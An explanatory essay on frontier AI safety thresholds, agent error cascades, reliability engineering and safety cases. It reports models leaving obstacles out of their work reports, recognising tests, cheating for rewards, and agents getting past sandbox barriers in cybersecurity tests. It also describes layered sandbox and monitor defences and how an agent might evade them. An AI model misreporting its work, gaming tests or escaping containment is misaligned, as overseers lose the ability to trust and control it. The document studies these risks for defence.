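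On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In the institute's simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests had found the opposite. The two organisations used different simulations, and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so neither result establishes how it behaves in real work. But if OpenAI had set a pass mark in advance, the model might have passed one set of tests and failed the other.

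OpenAI released two further models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026: *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). That was 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1. Both new models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the High level for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

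In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the safety document published with the two models. On most tests of behaviour they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That is uncomfortably close to the deception that had counted against GPT-6.1. OpenAI's headline comparisons were with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much OpenAI had fixed.

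Mowshowitz also argued that when the last release is the standard, equal scores could hide worse behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Comparing each model only with the one before can also lead a company to accept worse results gradually, as happened with the shuttle's O-rings, unless it keeps an absolute limit as well.

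### Pass marks and acceptable risk

Some developers have published exact numerical limits. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The framework also required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These are bright-line rules, since anyone with the test and the model could check the result.

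The people who write a safety test have as much influence over whether a model passes as those who set the pass mark. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into giving disallowed help with cybersecurity, the model refused 91.5% of requests. The remaining 8.5% would exceed a limit of 5%. But OpenAI had chosen requests designed to defeat the model's refusals, and its other safeguards might have blocked many of the answers. A weaker model could easily score better on simpler requests.

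A limit of 1 in 20 is also less strict than it looks. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 versions would have a better than even chance of getting one. A model can also pass a small test by luck. One that really answers 7% of restricted queries would pass a test of 100 about 16% of the time, and if it failed, its developer could make a minor change and test it again.

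xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, reported a dishonesty rate of 49% for the version that reasons before answering, up from 43% for the previous model. The new rate was close to the company's limit on dishonesty but still within it.

Neither limit follows from a statement of how much harm is acceptable. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies should start from such a statement, such as that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This is more principled than picking an ability that sounds dangerous, and it lets companies compare different risks. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then basing decisions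 on those. They thought governments had the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Converting an acceptable risk into a limit on capability is difficult. Suppose a government accepts an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year that someone makes a biological weapon with a model's help, and that 20 groups try each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 20,000. A trial with a few hundred volunteers would be far too small to detect that effect. The company would have to choose an easier measurement, such as a score on laboratory questions, and ask experts how it relates to the risk. Stating the acceptable risk still helps, because others can then challenge each step of the reasoning.

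### A government stop without published criteria

Jackson wanted governments to decide, and in June 2026 this partly happened, though without the public framework that Jackson wanted. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement under which the US government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licence. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

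The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a model within days, even after its release, which no voluntary framework can guarantee. It also shows the weakness of judgement without published criteria, because a company can't prepare safeguards for a threshold it doesn't know, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about how it tests models. Without knowing what danger officials had in mind, nobody can say whether the 19-day withdrawal prevented harm or was a false alarm.

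Secrecy is partly justified, since attackers could learn from detailed criteria which abilities to look for. But a government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the type of risk, who decides and the conditions for lifting a stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its numerical goals for reactor risk, so critics can at least argue about whether the goals are right.

### A shared limit based on prediction

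OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would replace separate company policies with shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The leading developers would agree on these limits and revise them over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. Shared limits would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause, because no company would have to stop alone.

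Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. For n pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the first piece a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, its uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

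Perplexity has advantages as the measure for a bright-line rule. A computer can calculate it without anyone grading answers. Developers can measure it throughout the early stage of training, before a model can do anything dangerous, and models take longer to reach a perfect score on it than on the tests that became too easy for Astra and Claude Opus 4.6.

But companies would first have to agree on the details. Models divide text into pieces of different lengths, which changes their perplexity. If two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, they predict it equally well, but a model that divides it into 250 pieces has a perplexity of 16, while one that divides it into 200 has a perplexity of 32. Measuring per character instead of per piece would solve this. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI has measured its own models on its own code, which keeps the test out of other companies'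 training data but prevents outsiders from repeating it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could train a model without the kind of text used in the measurement. The model would predict that text badly and stay within the limit while improving at everything else.

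Kaplan's other objection is that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not reflect, much as capital rules can push banks towards assets with low risk weights. This could make AI more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn rewards by cheating. OpenAI had paused this kind of training in August. A second limit on what the finished model can do would close part of the gap, but it would depend on the same tests that had already forced both companies to fall back on expert opinion.

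## Cascades among AI agents and the reach of reliability engineering

Many AI models now work as agents, which plan a task, use software tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies also connect agents into teams, where one agent can build on another's mistake. Developers' safety frameworks call for tests of each new model, but testing models one at a time reveals little about how mistakes spread between them.

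### How one agent's error reaches another

An agent often receives another agent's conclusion without the evidence behind it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, without any single part appearing to have failed.

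Agents also lose information when they summarise work for each other. If each summary keeps a crucial warning 95% of the time, the warning survives six handoffs in only 74% of cases. Permissions can get lost in the same way. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and co-workers in which agents delegated tasks down a hierarchy. In some hierarchies, longer chains led to more violations of the original authorisation even when the agents completed more of the work, so measuring only completed tasks would have shown an improvement.

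A second agent can check the first, but the two may share blind spots. If an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and a checker misses 10% of those mistakes, only 1% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. But if both agents run on the same model, the checker may lack the same knowledge and miss, say, 60% of the mistakes, which raises the figure to 6%. This is a common-cause failure, like one that disables both channels of a reactor's shutdown system. Varun Bhardwaj and two co-workers found in 2026 that agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates makes a team look safer than it is.

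### Measurements of the spread

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same computing budget. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did some of both.

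| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 in the last column is an estimate, based on the agents' written records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that teams failed 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible. A single agent already failed 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the table imply an even lower ratio.

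Independent agents also sent each other no messages, so the figure of 17.2 reflects mistakes that nobody corrected before the program joined the answers, rather than errors passing from one agent to the next. Error amplification did not significantly predict success on its own once the researchers allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, so it would be a poor basis for a deployment limit.

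The type of task mattered much more than the averages suggest. Financial analysis splits into separate questions, and centralised teams completed 63% of those tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, they completed 28%, compared with 57% for a single agent. Centralised teams therefore failed about 43% less often than a single agent in financial analysis and about 66% more often in Minecraft planning.

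Checking also removed some kinds of error and added others. Agents left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams and 11.2% in decentralised ones, compared with 24.1% when they worked independently. But in hybrid teams, which had the most channels of communication, rounding errors spread further, and 12.4% of cases involved misunderstandings or conflicts between agents, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

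These results come from 2025 models, and the main comparison used teams of at most four agents. Two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks for each combination of arrangement and model, so each success rate on those sets was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

A simple model shows how good a coordinator has to be. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) assumes that n agents each make an error with probability p, independently, and that the team fails if any error survives. If the coordinator catches a share d of the errors, then

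chance of team failure = 1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]ⁿ

With four agents and p at 5%, the team fails 18.5% of the time without a coordinator, or 3.7 times as often as one agent. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the errors lowers this to 4.9%, about the same as one agent. The paper warns against putting Kim's amplification figures into this formula, since they measure something else. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely when the agents are built on the same model.

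Using different models could reduce shared errors, but it may bring in weaker agents. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

The clearest measurement of errors triggering other errors comes from self-driving cars. In 2024, Fenglian Pan and co-workers injected errors into three parts of a simulated car's perception system, two that detect objects and one that works out the car's position. They modelled each part's error rate as

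its own error rate + the rate triggered by recent errors in the other parts

This fitted the data better than models that treated the parts as independent. The researchers had planted the first errors, so they could separate an error's origin from its consequences, which is very hard to do with an ordinary list of incidents.

### What a limit could measure

Pan and colleagues suggest several quantities that engineers could measure in a team of agents. Propagation depth is the number of handoffs an error survives. Cascade radius is how far the damage reaches, for example the number of agents affected. Engineers could also measure how much the team depends on one central agent, and how long people take to detect a failure and recover from it.

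A company could turn any of these into a bright-line rule. For instance, it might refuse to deploy a team of agents if more than 1% of planted errors spread to more than five agents. By the rule of three, engineers would need to plant about 300 errors without seeing one spread that far to show, with 95% confidence, that the team meets the limit. The result would apply only to the kinds of error they had thought to plant.

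Limits on spread and recovery time need to be set together. Suppose an agent produces one faulty output, and each faulty output leads to an average of 1.5 more ten minutes later, a propagation rate above 1 in the branching model. If staff stop the agents after 30 minutes, they have about 8 faulty outputs to correct. If they take two hours, they have about 390. A one-hour response could be too slow for fast agents even if it is ample for slow ones.

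Researchers can already measure most of these quantities in the laboratory. The 2026 benchmark OrchestraBench, for example, injects faults into teams of agents to test how they fail and recover. But Pan and colleagues found no long-term field records that combine failures with how much the agents were used and how they were connected. They describe today's controls as sound practice and say nobody has quantified their effect on failures in the field. They also report no trial of a deployment limit based on propagation depth, cascade radius or recovery time, so the choice of threshold would rest on expert judgement.

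Such a limit also needs someone who can enforce it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. One organisation may run all the agents, several may share a platform with agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. A single organisation can stop the whole system only in the first setting. In the other two, each company could keep its own agents within limits while a failure spread through other companies' agents, much as Spain's grid was within its voltage limit when generators began to disconnect.

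### What carries over from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have spent decades estimating how often equipment fails and deciding what to do about it. Some people inside AI companies want to adopt their methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and called for AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. Others doubt that methods developed for pumps and valves can work on AI, at least for now.

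Part of the problem is a lack of failure data, as a former ExxonMobil engineer points out in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The essay gives only its author's views. Refinery engineers usually have years of records and detailed models of what causes accidents, while AI developers have benchmarks, which measure what a model can do.

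The engineer uses a risk matrix, a chart that sorts dangers by probability and harm. The essay roughly estimates that a well-run refinery accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any single hazard will kill one person. It takes its estimate of the chance of human extinction caused by AI, 5% to 10%, from a 2023 survey of AI experts. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The survey's lower figure of 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit.

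The engineer concludes that a mature industry would stop at once. The 5% is a pooled judgement about something that has never happened, so nobody can check its accuracy. It also covers the whole field over an unspecified period, whereas the refinery's limit is for one year. But even if the experts overestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, it would still be about 17 times Compton's limit. The conclusion therefore depends less on the exact estimate than on accepting that extinction is a realistic outcome.

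Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about the data because companies could collect it. They analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving cars left autonomous mode during tests on Californian roads. Waymo had almost four times as many of these events as Zoox, but it drove much further, so its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's apparent improvement of 2% a month could have been chance. A list of AI incidents can't support comparisons like these if it omits how much people used each system. For agents, the equivalent of miles might be hours of work or the number of tool calls.

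Even good failure records go out of date when the system changes. Suppose a company's agents work a combined 1,000 hours a day for 60 days without a serious failure. The rule of three then supports a failure rate below about 1 in 20,000 hours. If the company replaces the model on day 61, it no longer knows how much of that evidence applies. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a repair, by retesting the affected parts and comparing failure rates before and after. This works for common failures, but rare ones may not have time to appear before the next update.

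Behaviour can also change between testing and use. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only after a puncture. Developers sometimes find an unwanted behaviour with a test, then train the model to pass that test. The model may learn to behave better or to recognise the test. In the second case, training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one, and the test results look better.

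In February 2026, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, raised the related problem that without an understanding of how a system works, a good test record may reveal little about how it will perform in new conditions. A car that almost never fails on a warm indoor track may fail constantly in freezing rain. Byrnes used to work alongside engineers who built a sensor for a spacecraft that would fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test it there, so they tested it against heat and radiation on Earth and used their understanding of the physics to predict how it would behave.

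Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wanted AI safety researchers to write detailed specifications with tolerances, as other engineers do. An engineer can specify how far a bridge may sway under a given load and wind. Byrnes asks what the specification would be for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company. In 1994, nobody could have written down what Amazon's founder should do about cloud computing, because that business did not exist. Such an AI would be valuable because it would do things its designers had not foreseen.

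Byrnes thinks AI developers still need engineering practice. When a system must work the first time, in conditions nobody can reproduce, its developers need to understand it deeply and test their predictions against results. Byrnes regards this as the minimum for advanced AI and thinks the field is nowhere near achieving it. Byrnes and Achiam therefore disagree mainly about whether long specifications would help before developers have that understanding.

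One reply is that engineers can specify what an AI must not do, or build reliable barriers around a system they don't understand. A switch that cuts the power to a data centre is simple enough to test thoroughly. Pan and colleagues want every consequential action to pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable. Fixed rules at the checkpoint would block forbidden actions, while a monitor would look for suspicious sequences of permitted ones. Such a checkpoint seems the most promising use of reliability engineering on current systems, because engineers can build it without a theory of how the model thinks.

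The barrier does need to hold against the model, though. Unlike a stuck valve, an AI agent can search for a way around a barrier. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents got past the barriers around them and reached real systems. Pan and colleagues treat those incidents as failures of the whole setup, including network access and oversight. Engineers can test a barrier against today's agents, but the results may not apply to more capable ones.

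### Safety cases

If no measurement can show whether a system is safe, its developer can write a safety case, which sets out the reasoning for others to check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

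A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has evidence. Suppose a company claims that a training run will not harm anyone outside the laboratory. It might argue that the sandbox (an isolated computer environment) will block 90% of the model's attempts to get out, that monitors will detect 90% of escapes, and that staff will stop 90% of the detected escapes in time. If the three barriers fail independently, 19 attempts in 1,000 get through. A reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each figure, or ask whether an intruder who controls the sandbox could also switch off the monitors. An expert who only says that the run looks safe gives a reviewer much less to question.

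OpenAI moved towards this method on 28 September 2026, after its training pauses that summer. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

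The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. The documents cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. Someone then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, staff must start a plan to pause every affected run.

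This procedure puts bright-line rules inside a decision that rests on judgement. The automatic pause takes effect whether or not anyone thinks the alert is serious. A leader's veto can stop a run but cannot authorise one. Suppose three leaders each have a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous run and a 5% chance of stopping a safe one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the run is 94% for a dangerous run and 14% for a safe one. In practice they all read the same documents and work for the same company, so the protection is probably weaker.

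### Cases written to reach a conclusion

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want permission to proceed. They choose the claims, tests and evidence, and can keep revising until the argument looks complete. MIRI's engineer observes in a footnote that companies facing a plant shutdown will try every alternative first, often including motivated reasoning.

This has happened with aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol plane of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case did not identify the danger. The people responsible for it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the case largely as paperwork.

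John Rushby of the research institute SRI International and Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 that addresses this problem. Authors must search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. The case is complete only when no remaining doubt would change the decision. The method also asks how strongly each piece of evidence favours a claim over its opposite:

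strength of evidence = chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose reviewers are 80% confident that a model will not attack its monitors, and it then passes a long series of tests. A safe model would pass 99% of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 10% of the time, the strength of the evidence is 9.9, and the reviewers' confidence should rise to about 98%. But if an unsafe model can usually recognise a test, it might pass 90% of the time. The strength is then 1.1, and confidence should rise only to about 81%. The same perfect score could appear in both safety cases, so reviewers have to ask how likely an unsafe model would be to pass.

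No formula can make the authors think of every defeater, and someone still has to estimate the chances. Dissenters therefore matter a great deal, and they need to feel safe. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, which the three dispute. Whoever is right, an employee who fears dismissal is less likely to write a blunt dissent report.

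A company could measure how well its reviewers resist a persuasive case by giving them some cases with deliberate flaws. If they approved 6 of 20 flawed cases, the company would estimate that they miss roughly 30% of such flaws, though the true figure could be from about 12% to 54%. It would also need to include sound cases to count false alarms.
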